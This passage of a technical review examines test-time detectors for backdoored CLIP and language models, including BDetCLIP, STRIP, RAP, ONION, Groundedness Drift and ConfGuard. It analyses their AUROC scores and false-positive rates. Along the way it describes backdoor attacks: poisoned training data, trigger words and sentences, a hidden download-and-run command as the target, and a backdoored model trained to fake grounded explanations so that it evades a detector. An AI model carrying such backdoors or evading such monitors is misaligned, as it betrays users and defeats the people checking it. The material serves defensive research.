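|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 0.987 | 0.887 | 0.966 | 0.959 |
| 20 words | 0.981 | 0.777 | 0.952 | 0.920 |
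| 30 words | 0.980 | 0.644 | 0.955 | 0.868 |

The detector went from fairly good to poor against the blended trigger, although the model and images were the same in each row. Niu and colleagues suggest that longer random text destroys more of the prompt's meaning, which increases Ω for triggered images until it resembles Ω for clean ones. The effect can't be limited to the target class, which supplies only one of the 1,000 terms. In the linear form, new sentences change D, and the new direction separates triggered from clean images less well.

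The 10-word results are within 0.001 of those from another experiment that used one relevant description per class, so the length experiment probably used one too. In the main test, BDetCLIP scored 0.943 against the same blended attack. Longer sentences might therefore lower the score less in that setting, but the preprints do not report a test of this.

Other changes to the text had mixed effects. Using five relevant descriptions instead of one raised the AUROC for the blended trigger from 0.887 to 0.928 but slightly lowered it for the label-consistent version, from 0.959 to 0.956. Replacing the unrelated text with the standard class sentence lowered the average AUROC over four attacks from 0.964 to 0.862. Replacing the relevant descriptions instead lowered the average less, and it raised the AUROC against the label-consistent blended attack from 0.942 to 0.974.

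The attack's success can also depend on the wording, which complicates the claim that the text doesn't affect the model's decision on triggered images. With banana as the target and a patch as the trigger, the attack succeeded 98.5% of the time with the standard sentences, 82.1% with the unrelated text added, and only 2.1% with the detailed descriptions. The drop was much smaller for some other targets, such as basketball, for which the attack still succeeded 96.2% of the time.

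*Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* reports that a clean image stays close to paraphrases of its predicted caption, while a triggered image matches the attacker's caption but not its paraphrases, and it builds a detector on this difference. A change of wording can therefore affect triggered images more than clean ones. This is compatible with BDetCLIP's finding because BDetCLIP sums differences over all classes, whereas the newer method examines only texts equivalent to the predicted caption. Whether a CLIP model shows "text insensitivity" thus depends on how the text is changed and how the effect is measured.

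### The false-positive rate behind an AUROC

The preprints describe how to choose ε but do not report the FPR or TPR at the resulting threshold. This emphasis on ranking samples is common. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), which looks for poisoned pairs in CLIP's training data, calls correct ranking the most crucial objective and leaves the defender to adjust the threshold. That is reasonable for a training set, where discarding some clean pairs may do little harm, but a detector that screens users' images has to accept or reject each one.

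If the scores of clean and triggered images both follow normal distributions with the same spread, the AUROC determines the whole ROC curve.

| AUROC | TPR at an FPR of 1% | FPR needed for a TPR of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.990 | 83% | 5% |
| 0.930 | 41% | 33% |
| 0.887 | 27% | 47% |
| 0.644 | 4% | 87% |

These figures are calculated under an assumption, not measured on BDetCLIP. They show how much its best and worst AUROCs on ImageNet-1K, 0.993 and 0.930, differ in practice, although both seem high. At 0.930, catching 95% of the triggered images would mean rejecting about 11,500 of the 35,000 clean ones. With the real distributions, that number could be lower or higher.

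The high share of triggered test images does not inflate the AUROC, because it compares one triggered image with one clean image at a time. Raising the share to 50% and 70% changed BDetCLIP's ImageNet-1K results by at most 0.002. However, the share strongly affects the proportion of alarms that are correct. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, about 89% of alarms would be correct if 30% of the images were triggered, but fewer than 2% would be correct if one image in a thousand were triggered.

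All these tests used backdoored CLIP models, so their results on clean images show how BDetCLIP ranks harmless inputs to a compromised model. The preprints report no false positive rate for a CLIP model without a backdoor.

### When a clean image would score low

The formula implies several ways a clean image could fall below the threshold. These are inferences that the preprints' experiments do not test.

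The most plausible cause is that the descriptions don't suit the type of image. Niu and colleagues gave GPT-4 an example answer to imitate, which describes a goldfish's bright orange colouring and shiny scales. Such text helps with a colour photograph but not with a pencil sketch or an X-ray. If the relevant text fits such an image only slightly better than the unrelated text does, every difference is close to zero. A sketch with differences of 0.01, 0.00 and 0.01 would have an Ω of 0.02, the same as the triggered photograph in the earlier example.

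An image could also resemble the unrelated sentences. GPT-4's sample sentence describes a sunlit city street. If many of the 1,000 sentences had similar themes, a clean photograph of a street would match rⱼ unusually well for many classes at once. One badly chosen sentence has more effect in a task with few classes, because there are fewer other terms to average it out. With ten classes, it affects a tenth of the terms.

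The strong results on Food-101 and Caltech-101 do not rule this out. Both collections consist largely of ordinary photographs, and the descriptions were generated specifically for their classes. More importantly, each AUROC covers only one collection. If a new type of image lowered Ω by the same amount for clean and triggered inputs, the AUROC would not change, but a threshold chosen on ordinary photographs would flag more clean images. Measuring this effect would require running clean sketches or scans through BDetCLIP with ε already fixed and counting how many it flags.

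## Perturbing text that may itself contain the trigger

Trap on Text and BDetCLIP change the text and leave the image alone, so a trigger in the image survives. A text classifier, such as a spam filter, takes only text. Its trigger is a word or sentence in that text, and a detector that edits the text may delete it. Triggered inputs can then look less stable than clean ones, and a rule that treats stability as suspicious would rank the clean inputs as more suspicious.

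### STRIP: replacing most of the words

The idea of detecting a trigger by its resistance to perturbation began with images, in *STRIP* (2019), the image-blending detector that Niu and colleagues compared with BDetCLIP. It treats low entropy across the blends as the sign of a trigger. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, adapted it to text. Their version works as follows:

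1. Make N copies of the input.
2. For each copy, draw a text from a held-out set and pick its most characteristic words, those that are frequent in it but rare elsewhere.
3. Use these words to replace 70% of the words in the copy, at random positions.
4. Classify every copy and average the output entropies.

The score is

H = (1/N) × [H₁ + … + H_N]

where Hₙ is the entropy for copy n, here in bits, so that the maximum with two classes is 1. STRIP flags the input if H is at or below a threshold. For film reviews, Gao and colleagues took the replacement words from reviews of the class that the model had not predicted. At an FPR of 3%, this raised the TPR from 89.7% to 97.95%.

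The table shows the scores for four invented reviews, each with five copies. The threshold is 0.293 bits, which gave an FPR of 3% in the film-review experiment.

| Review | Probability of "negative" in the five copies | Average entropy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, mildly negative | 0.90, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.858 | Clean |
| Clean, strongly negative | 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.80 | 0.244 | Triggered |
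| Clean, negative until the words change | 0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.128 | Triggered |
| Triggered, with the trigger intact in every copy | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.081 | Triggered |

The strongly negative review calls the film dreadful, tedious or insulting in almost every sentence. After STRIP replaces 70 of its 100 words, enough criticism remains to justify the model's continued high confidence, so the alarm is false.

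The replacement words turn the third review into a positive one, and the model confidently changes its answer in every copy. This is the opposite of text insensitivity, but STRIP flags the review because its score averages the copies' entropy and does not compare their labels with the original one. Trap on Text's confidence gap has the same weakness. This kind of false alarm follows from the formula, but Gao and colleagues did not test for it.

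In one experiment, they planted ten triggers in a model that sorts consumer complaints into ten categories. For some triggers, STRIP missed a large share of the attacks at FPRs of 0.5% and 1%, which they traced to a few clean complaints with extremely low entropy. Raising the FPR to 5% brought the miss rate below 3% for every trigger. They suggest that a larger test sample would also solve the problem, since such complaints are rare, but that would work only if the original sample happened to contain too many of them. If about 1% of clean complaints really have entropy as low as triggered ones, a larger sample would give a more precise estimate of that share but wouldn't reduce it.

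The TPR also falls quickly on the simpler task of detecting a single planted backdoor.

| Task and model | TPR at an FPR of 3% | TPR at an FPR of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LSTM | 97.95% | 80.1% |
| Consumer complaints, LSTM | 96.5% | 63.1% |
| Consumer complaints, convolutional network | 99.85% | 86.9% |

Gao and colleagues set these FPRs by choosing the threshold on the clean inputs they tested, so only the TPRs are findings. All 28 models in their evaluation contained a backdoor.

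### When the perturbation deletes the trigger

The film-review trigger in these experiments consisted of seven words scattered through a 100-word text. If STRIP replaces 70 words at random, it has only about a 7.5% chance of replacing all seven, compared with 70% for a one-word trigger.

A short calculation shows when this reverses the evidence. Suppose that a clean input keeps its label in a share s of the perturbed copies. A triggered input loses its trigger in a share r of them. Without the trigger, it still gets the attacker's label in a share u of cases, which is usually small because attackers add triggers to texts that would otherwise get a different label. If an intact trigger always works, the triggered input keeps its label in a share

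(1 − r) + r × u = 1 − r(1 − u)

of its copies. It looks more stable than the clean input only if r is below (1 − s) ÷ (1 − u). With s = 0.6 and u = 0.05, the turning point is 0.42. The seven-word trigger is well below that if any one of its words is enough to activate the backdoor, and the input keeps its label in 93% of copies. The one-word trigger is well above it, and the input keeps its label in only 33.5%, against 60% for the clean input. STRIP scores entropy instead of label changes, so its turning point will differ, but copies without the trigger enter its average in the same way.

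Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) reported results that fit this reversal in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*. They tested STRIP against six attacks on each of three datasets, at an FPR of about 5%. In five of the 18 settings, STRIP flagged a smaller share of triggered inputs than of clean ones. With a rare word as the trigger in SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, it flagged 2.01% of triggered inputs and 5.10% of clean ones. By Bayes' rule, an alarm in that setting multiplies the odds of a trigger by about 0.4, so it is mild evidence that the input is clean. The likely reason is that the perturbation deleted the trigger from some copies, although the rates alone do not show which ones.

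Replacing fewer words makes the trigger more likely to survive, but it also disturbs clean inputs less. In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested STRIP at replacement rates from 5% to 90% and reported its results at the best rate for each attack and dataset. The best rate was 5% for sentence triggers in film reviews and 70% for rare-word triggers in online comments labelled for toxicity. A defender who doesn't know the attack could not choose the rate this way, so the comparison favours STRIP. Even so, at an FPR of about 1%, STRIP missed 27.8% of triggered inputs in the film reviews and 72.8% in the online comments.

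### RAP: adding one tuned word

Yang and colleagues' method, RAP (robustness-aware perturbation), avoids deleting the trigger by adding a word to the text instead of replacing any. They assume that the defender has a label to protect, such as "not spam", which an attacker would probably target. The defender picks a rare word and adjusts only its embedding, the vector that represents the word inside the model, so that the word moderately lowers the probability of the protected label whenever it appears at the start of a clean text.

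Write d(x) for the fall in that probability when the defender adds the word to text x. With the default settings, training minimises the average over clean texts of

[0.1 − d(x)]⁺ + [d(x) − 0.3]⁺

where [z]⁺ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A fall of 0.04 costs 0.06, a fall of 0.20 costs nothing, and a fall of 0.45 costs 0.15. The upper limit keeps the word from becoming so strong that it overpowers a trigger too. When a text arrives and the model gives it the protected label, RAP adds the word, runs the model again, and raises an alarm if d(x) is below a threshold. If a clean review falls from 0.97 to 0.78 and a triggered one from 0.99 to 0.98, any threshold between 0.01 and 0.19 separates them.

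The method relies on triggers still working when the words around them change, much as a fixed-answer backdoor in an MLLM still works when the question changes. Yang and colleagues tested this by putting a trigger word into strings of random words. A backdoored model trained on product reviews still gave the attacker's label 99.56% of the time.

Yang and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for a suitable word to exist. Let σ be the size of the smallest change to the input's embedding that lowers the protected label's probability by at least δ on every clean text with that label. The same change can lower that probability on a triggered text by at most 2aσ ÷ b, where a is the highest probability of the attacker's label on any triggered text, minus one quarter, and b is a distance that the embedding of a text from another class can move without the model switching to the protected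 label. If 2aσ ÷ b is less than δ, a word that produces this change separates every triggered text from every clean one. They argue by analogy that real models meet this condition, since researchers have found tiny perturbations that fool a model on almost any input. They do not measure a, b or σ, so the case for RAP rests on the experiments.

In the main experiments, the defender used the backdoored model as received. At an FPR of about 1%, RAP missed at most 1.35% of attacks on sentiment classifiers and at most 9.67% on toxicity classifiers. When the defender first fine-tuned the model on clean data, RAP missed up to 8.86% of attacks on sentiment classifiers. RAP did worse in the later comparison by Chen and colleagues, who include two of RAP's authors. At an FPR of about 5%, it missed 43.6% of sentence-trigger attacks on SST-2 and 59.0% of one type of attack on a Twitter dataset. On average,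 it missed 9.3% of attacks on SST-2 and 13.6% on longer film reviews, while STRIP missed 77.4% and 27.2%.

The added word can also have little effect on the protected label's probability for a clean text. Suppose that it lowers the label's log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), by 2 for every text. A probability of 0.90 then falls to 0.55, but 0.99 falls only to 0.93 and 0.999 to 0.993. At a threshold of 0.1, RAP would flag the last two texts because their probabilities fall by less than 0.1, even though the change in log-odds is the same for all three. RAP, like STRIP, could therefore plausibly flag an emphatic clean review by mistake. Yang and colleagues do not break down RAP's false alarms by the model's confidence, and they report the accuracy of clean models but no detection results on them.

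### ONION and paraphrasing: removing the trigger on purpose

If deleting a trigger changes the label, a detector can look for that change. ONION, as Yang and colleagues describe it, removes words that don't fit the text before the text goes to the classifier. It uses a separate language model, such as GPT-2, to compute the text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is. It tries deleting each word in turn, then removes those whose deletion lowers the perplexity sharply. In their comparison, Yang and colleagues counted an attack as detected if the label then changed from the protected one to another.

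A label that survives the edit is suspicious under STRIP but reassuring under this use of ONION. The two methods therefore raise false alarms on different clean texts. The strongly negative review in the STRIP example does not raise one here, because deleting a few odd words leaves plenty of criticism. A review that depends on one unusual word, such as "a soporific two hours", may raise a false alarm because its label can change when ONION removes "soporific". STRIP would probably pass that review, since the label is easy to change.

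This approach works only if the edit removes the trigger and preserves the rest of the meaning. Fluent trigger sentences barely raise the perplexity, so ONION tends to leave them in. At an FPR of about 1%, it missed between 93.6% and 100% of sentence-trigger attacks in Yang and colleagues' main experiments on five datasets. After fine-tuning on clean data, the miss rate was lower in one case, at 82.9%. ONION also missed 52.2% of attacks that used rare-word triggers in offensive tweets. Swear words are often rare too, and when ONION removes them along with the trigger, the remaining text is inoffensive, so the predicted label does not change. Removing more words can make detection worse for the same reason. On Yelp reviews with a rare-word trigger, the miss rate rose from 3.5% to 11.6% as the permitted FPR rose from 1% to 5%.

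Paraphrasing is a more flexible way to remove a trigger. A language model rewrites the text, ideally dropping a stray token or odd phrase but keeping the meaning. A clean text should then keep its label, while a triggered one should revert to the label that fits its content. *ParaFuzz* (2023) uses ChatGPT for the rewriting, with a different style instruction for each model it examines, such as "Talk like a politician" or "Pen like a journalist". When an older OpenAI model, davinci-003, did the rewriting, *ParaFuzz* still outperformed the detectors it was compared with on most of nine test models. However, the backdoor may remain active if the paraphraser treats a trigger sentence as content and rewrites it faithfully, and a clean text's label may change if the paraphraser alters its meaning.

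A defender with full access to the model can perturb the model instead of the text. In *BDMMT* (2023), Wei, Fan and colleagues randomly change the model's weights and measure how much the prediction changes. Because the trigger stays in the text, a stable prediction is again suspicious. They report detecting more than 89% of triggered inputs on each of three datasets, but the defender must first retrain the model with their own backdoor to get training examples for the detector.

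These methods need different kinds of access, which often determines which one a defender can use.

| Method | What it changes | Access to the model | Other requirements | Suspicious result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Replaces words in many copies | Class probabilities | Held-out clean texts | Low average entropy |
| RAP | Adds one tuned word | Class probabilities and weights | Clean texts with the protected label | Small fall in probability |
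| ONION | Deletes improbable words | Predicted label | A second language model and clean texts | Changed label |
| Paraphrasing | Rewrites the text | Predicted label | A language model to paraphrase | Changed label |
| BDMMT | Alters the model's weights | Weights and retraining | Clean texts | Small change in probability |

They also differ in how much computation they need. RAP runs the classifier twice for each input. STRIP runs it once for the original and once for each copy, and with 20 copies this made processing a film review about four times slower. ONION calculates perplexity l + 1 times for a text of l words, or more than 200 times for a typical film review.

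### Auditing a classifier through its explanations

The August 2026 study *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* compares several of these ideas on two newer instruction-tuned language models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters. The models classify sentiment, question type, toxicity and news topic. The researchers planted four types of backdoor in each model for each of five datasets and averaged the results over three training runs. Each run used 200 clean test inputs and 300 triggered ones.

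The study's own detector, Groundedness Drift, does not perturb the text. It asks the model for a label and a one-sentence summary, then measures how much of the summary's wording comes from the input:

drift = 1 − the larger of two overlap scores

One overlap score is the share of the summary's content words that also occur in the input. The other compares the summary with each clause of the input and gives more weight to distinctive words. The idea is that a trigger changes the label without giving the model anything in the text to cite. If a backdoored model calls "this was god awful" positive and summarises it as "an exciting, well-made film", the overlap is zero and the drift is 1. But the accurate summary "the reviewer hated it" also has a drift of 1, because the score only matches words.

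Such summaries cannot have been common on these tasks, because Groundedness Drift caught almost every attack in most settings while flagging at most 3.7% of clean inputs. The study compares it with ONION, BBCaL and Chain-of-Scrutiny. BBCaL, by Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024), edits the input step by step and checks whether the predicted label stays the same, so it needs only the inputs and the predicted labels. Chain-of-Scrutiny asks the model to explain its reasoning and checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. For these three detectors, the study chose cutoffs afterwards so that each would flag no more than 5% of the clean test inputs. The table gives two results for Qwen. "Attacks missed" is the share of all triggered inputs that got the attacker's label and passed the detector.

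| Detector | AUROC, rare-word trigger, SST-2 | Attacks missed | FPR | AUROC, sentence trigger, AG News | Attacks missed | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness Drift | 0.999 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.994 | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| ONION | 0.893 | 49.0% | 5.0% | 0.699 | 73.3% | 5.0% |
| BBCaL | 0.266 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.075 | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Chain-of-Scrutiny | 0.788 | 42.3% | 1.5% | 0.487 | 100.0% | 0.0% |

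BBCaL's FPR was zero because its score takes only a few values, and so many clean inputs shared the value at the cutoff that none scored above it. It flagged almost nothing, clean or triggered, so the comparison does not show how it would perform at the 5% FPR it was allowed.

Its AUROCs are more informative. On Qwen, 15 of the 20 are below 0.5, a reversed ranking like the one STRIP showed on some backdoored CLIP models. Edits that delete the trigger would produce this pattern, but the study does not offer that explanation or report how often the trigger survived. The other five AUROCs range from 0.517 to 0.580, so a defender could not fix the detector by reversing its scores in every case.

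Groundedness Drift's one clear failure against ordinary attacks was on Qwen's news classifier, where it missed 50.3% of attacks triggered by a natural-sounding sentence about buying something from a store. On Mistral's classifier, it missed only 1.0% of attacks with this trigger. The researchers then trained Qwen to give the attacker's label and an explanation that looked grounded in the article. This lowered the detector's AUROC to between 0.365 and 0.565, which is close to chance or worse.

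For this harder case, the study adds a second detector, Unsupported Groundedness, which does edit the text. It prompts the model to quote its evidence, then has it classify the quotes alone, the article without them, and up to five parts of the article separately. Part of the detector's score is the share of these checks that give a suspicious result. As in STRIP, it is suspicious if the label stays the same after the quotes are removed. It is also suspicious if a separate part of the article gets a different label from the whole, because most parts won't contain the trigger.

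Suppose the trigger is in one of five parts and the other four get their true label. If the model quotes ordinary text, the quotes alone fail to reproduce the attacker's label and the rest of the article keeps it, so six of the seven checks give suspicious results. If the model quotes the trigger, the checks on the quotes and on the rest of the article both look normal, and only four results are suspicious. A clean article can also score high if only one of its parts makes the topic clear.

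The second detector raised the AUROC to between 0.630 and 0.670. At an FPR of 10%, it still missed between 46.2% and 63.3% of attacks, and it needed up to 12 model calls per input. All the FPRs in the study come from clean inputs to backdoored models.

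## False positives on clean models that are over-confident

Legitimate training can make a clean model almost as confident in its answers as a backdoored model is in the attacker's sentence. This could cause false alarms in Trap on Text (ToT), the detector from Rong and colleagues. ToT measures the confidence drift gap (CDG), the difference in output entropy between the real question and a random one, and treats a small gap as a sign of a trigger.

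### How sharper probabilities shrink the gap

Before a model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, it gives each one a raw score called a logit. With two options, only the difference d between their logits matters, and the leading option gets a probability of

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose a clean model answers a two-option question. The logit difference is 4 with the real prompt and 1 with the random one, and the same option leads both times. The entropies are 0.090 and 0.582 nats, so CDG is about 0.49. Multiplying all the logits by 5 makes the differences 20 and 5. The entropies fall to almost zero and 0.040 nats, and CDG falls to about 0.04. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, still gives the same answers. With a threshold τ of 0.1, CDG would flag this input on the sharpened model but not on the original.

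| Logits multiplied by | Top probability, real prompt | Top probability, random prompt | Entropy, real prompt | Entropy, random prompt | CDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.622 | 0.365 | 0.663 | 0.298 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.731 | 0.090 | 0.582 | 0.492 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.881 | 0.003 | 0.365 | 0.362 |
| 3 | over 0.9999 | 0.953 | 0.000 | 0.191 | 0.191 |
| 5 | over 0.9999 | 0.993 | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

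The gap grows between the first two rows because entropy falls faster for the real question than for the random one, and ToT relies on this difference. Once the entropy for the real prompt is close to zero, CDG is almost equal to the entropy for the random prompt and shrinks as that entropy falls. This kind of false alarm therefore requires the model to be confident on nonsense questions as well as familiar ones. Confidence on familiar questions alone can even help the detector.

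ToT also checks whether a phrase occurs in both answers, and this check may still clear the input. Scaling the logits doesn't change greedy answers, so it doesn't change the result of this check. The check finds nothing if the model replies with a single letter or with two sentences that share no phrase. A rule that requires both signals then passes the input, while a rule that requires only one flags it because of CDG. Both rules flag the input if the model gives the same sentence both times. The ablation in the ToT paper fits the one-signal rule better, so the phrase check probably does little to prevent false positives.

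Sampling makes the problem slightly worse. Suppose the two options are sentences with no phrase in common, and the model samples its answer according to their probabilities. Multiplying the logits by five raises the chance that both prompts produce the same sentence from about 72% to 99%, so the phrase check would also find more matches.

### How clean training makes a model over-confident

Supervised fine-tuning normally minimises −ln p, where p is the probability of the desired token. If the right option's logit is 4 higher than the wrong option's, the loss is 0.018, and multiplying the logits by 5 brings it almost to zero. If the right option's logit is 4 lower, the same multiplication raises the loss from 4.0 to 20.

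A model that already gets its training examples right can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident. Greater confidence raises the loss only on examples the model gets wrong, and few of those remain in a small training set after several epochs (passes through the data). By then, the model's accuracy on new questions may have stopped improving. Narrow data makes over-confidence worse because similar examples are easier to fit and teach the model little about when to be unsure.

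*Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports that entropy usually falls when a model trains to convergence, as its high probabilities rise and its low ones fall. But supervised fine-tuning does not always lower entropy. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) measured the average entropy of fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, with eight sampled solutions per problem. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the entropy slightly. DFT, a variant that puts more weight on tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, lowered it the most. Long solutions to hard problems differ greatly from one-letter answers, so the result may not carry over to ToT's test sets, but a defender can't assume that a fine-tuned model has lower entropy than the original.

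The evidence is stronger for reinforcement learning, in which the model samples answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. In one run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes early experiments for an open reasoning model in which entropy often fell rapidly. Test performance improved when the training objective included a term to keep entropy up.

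*UloRL* (2025) attributes the fall in entropy to continued training on tokens that the model has already mastered. The researchers set the cutoff for mastery at 0.99 and excluded mastered tokens from the updates for correct answers. Entropy then rose during training instead of falling in all three models they tried. This suggests that the damage comes less from learning the task than from continuing to reward the model after it has learned it.

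Low entropy may only reflect competence, so these measurements alone do not establish over-confidence. However, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that the models whose entropy collapsed most were also the worst calibrated. It also identifies the diversity of the training data as one of three factors that influence entropy. The collapse is avoidable. *CRISP* (2026), a distillation method that shortens a model's reasoning, kept the entropy of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B close to its starting value for the 99 steps plotted.

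### Training that minimises entropy directly

Some methods lower entropy on purpose. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses as a training objective nearly the same quantity that Rong and colleagues use to measure confidence. Rong and colleagues cite the paper as an inspiration for measuring confidence by entropy. In the simplest of its three methods, the model writes an answer to each prompt, and training then reduces the entropy at every token of that answer without checking whether the answer is right.

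Developers have a good reason to train a model to minimise entropy, because doing so can improve its reasoning. Without any labelled answers, the method raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on five mathematics tests from 24.9 to 40.2. Reinforcement learning with checked answers reached 42.1 or 43.9, depending on the algorithm. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains from entropy minimisation across several model families, and *Entropy Regularization* (2026) adds an entropy penalty to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on verified solutions. A customer's clean model could therefore have very low entropy because someone trained it to.

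The gains depend on the model being right when it is confident. On Llama-3.1-8B, entropy minimisation raised the same five-test average only from 19.6 to 20.5. On a task that involves predicting an individual's value judgements, Qwen's accuracy went from 65.9% to 66.0%. If the training lowered entropy there as intended, it made the model more confident but hardly more accurate.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, show the turning point more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to reduce its entropy on a single mathematics problem, about wind pressure on a sail. After ten steps, its average score on four mathematics tests had risen by 24.7 points. With further training, the loss kept falling but the scores declined, which they describe as over-confidence. Because the loss is the entropy itself, the model was becoming more confident as it became less accurate,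 at least if the entropy on the training problem is representative. They repeated the runs with 16 random seeds, and scores differed by up to a factor of two between seeds.

In their comparison, entropy minimisation skewed the distribution of the model's logits to the right, while reinforcement learning skewed it to the left. When reinforcement learning followed entropy minimisation, the skewness fell from 1.54 to 1.47. This need not conflict with the entropy measurements above or mean that reinforcement learning makes a model less confident. Skewness is calculated over the logits of the whole vocabulary, most of which belong to tokens the model will almost never choose, while entropy depends mainly on the few highest logits.

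A provider can also sharpen the output without training. Agarwal and colleagues' third method adjusts the logits at each step to reduce the entropy until it reaches a floor, which works best between 0.1 and 0.5. The adjustment doesn't change which token is most probable. If it brings the entropy down to a floor of 0.1 for both the real and the random prompt, each average entropy lies between 0 and 0.1, so CDG cannot exceed 0.1 for any input. Every clean input would then raise an alarm at a threshold above 0.1. A defender with access to the unadjusted logits can avoid this by computing CDG from them.

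### Whether the confidence extends to nonsense

Almost all these measurements use meaningful prompts. They show that the entropy for the real question can fall, which on its own makes CDG larger. A false alarm requires low entropy for the random question, and evidence of that is much harder to find.

The best hint comes from the one-problem experiment, where training on one question about wind pressure also raised the model's score on a set of programming tasks from 48.9 to 65.1 and on logic puzzles from 1.0 to 17.4. The change clearly spread well beyond the training prompt. But these scores measure accuracy rather than entropy, and a programming task is still a coherent request. The entropy plots in the ToT paper suggest the opposite for the typical clean input, but they do not rule out a different result after longer or more aggressive training.

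If the training data contains no random prompts, the usual training loss does not directly limit the model's confidence on them. That confidence depends on how the model generalises from its training data, and it could differ between two models with the same accuracy and the same entropy on ordinary questions.

### ConfGuard and runs of confident tokens

ConfGuard provides measured false-positive rates for a detector that treats high confidence as suspicious. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfGuard*, designed it for text-only language models. It is an input-level detector, but unlike ToT it leaves the prompt alone and watches the model's confidence as it writes:

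1. At each step, take the probability of the most probable next token.
2. If the probability is above 0.99, add one to a counter. Otherwise, reset the counter to zero.
3. If the counter reaches 10, raise an alarm and stop the answer.
4. If the answer ends first, or reaches 50 tokens, treat the input as clean.

The pseudocode in an earlier version of the paper raises the alarm only when the counter exceeds 10. The main results are the same in both versions, so it is unclear which rule produced them.

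The method adds little time because the model produces these probabilities anyway. In a test on Llama, the average response time rose from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds. Requiring ten such tokens in a row is also strict, since the model must give the whole phrase a probability of more than 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, given what comes before it.

Sharpening can make ConfGuard flag a clean answer, and showing this requires no assumption about random prompts. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, nine of them with probabilities above 0.99. At the sixth token, the model gives its first choice a probability of 0.91 and one alternative 0.09, which resets the counter for the run. If all the logits double, the first choice rises to just over 0.99. The text of the answer stays the same, but the run is now ten tokens long, so ConfGuard flags it.

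Wang and colleagues attribute the confidence of backdoored models to repetition. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 examples and the provider trains for three epochs, training repeats the attacker's sentence 3,000 times but each clean example only three times. The model therefore memorises the sentence far more strongly and produces it with high confidence, a pattern Wang and colleagues call "sequence lock".

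This argument counts whole clean answers, but different answers can share wording. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a longer version of the paper, the clean answers for both multiple-choice datasets begin with "The answer is". Training on CommonsenseQA used 9,740 questions for two epochs, so the model would have seen these words about 17,500 times and the attacker's sentence about 1,950 times. By the same reasoning, it should be very sure of the clean wording too. Such formulaic answers can cause false alarms even in a well-calibrated model, although a short template must be followed by several more confident tokens to complete a run of ten.

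### False-positive rates on three models

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA, on SIQA (multiple-choice questions about social situations) and on UltraChat (open-ended conversations). They poisoned 10% of the training examples with one of five triggers: rare words, a sentence structure, or the style of the Bible, Shakespeare or poetry. In the main experiments, the attacker's target was a command that downloads and runs a script. The table gives the FPR as a percentage, averaged over the five triggers.

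| Model | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.65 | 5.27 | 7.77 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 9.42 | 3.79 | 8.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.44 | 6.02 | 18.58 |

ConfGuard's average TPR was at least 94% in all nine settings, but it also stopped nearly one in five clean CommonsenseQA answers from Qwen. Even the false positive rates of about 5% on UltraChat would be troublesome in a chat service, where ConfGuard would cut off about one ordinary reply in twenty.

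These rates are for clean inputs to backdoored models. An output can be confident enough to raise an alarm even without a trigger, but these rates don't measure how often that happens in a clean model, whose training data would contain no competing target.

Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen CommonsenseQA or similar data in earlier training, which would make it more confident on the dataset's clean questions. If this plausible conjecture is right, a model could raise false alarms because of training done before the customer uploaded anything. Wang and colleagues could have tested it by comparing the three models' confidence on the same questions before fine-tuning.

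But earlier exposure cannot be the whole explanation. The same Qwen model, fine-tuned on the same questions, had an FPR of 3.30% with the sentence-structure trigger and 25.26% with the rare-word trigger. The longer version repeats the experiments with two more targets, a sentence with a web link and a hidden button in HTML. Qwen's FPR reached 60.12% with the rare-word trigger and the web-link target. DeepSeek's reached 41.37% with the sentence-structure trigger and the hidden button, which is higher than Qwen's rate in most settings. Qwen's earlier training was identical in every run, so something about the fine-tuning, the poisoned data or the test must account for the differences. On UltraChat, by contrast, the FPR stayed between 3.04% and 7.25% across all 45 combinations of model, trigger and target.

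Small samples may explain part of the variation. For Llama with the rare-word trigger on CommonsenseQA, the longer version reports FPRs of 13.79% for ConfGuard, 34.48% for a variant that scores perplexity, and, for two other detectors, 6.89% for ONION and 51.72% for CleanGen. These equal 4, 10, 2 and 15 out of 29, so the rates were apparently calculated from 29 clean outputs, although the test set has 1,221 questions. The corresponding rates are consistent with 155 outputs for the Bible-style trigger and about 1,220 for the sentence-structure trigger.

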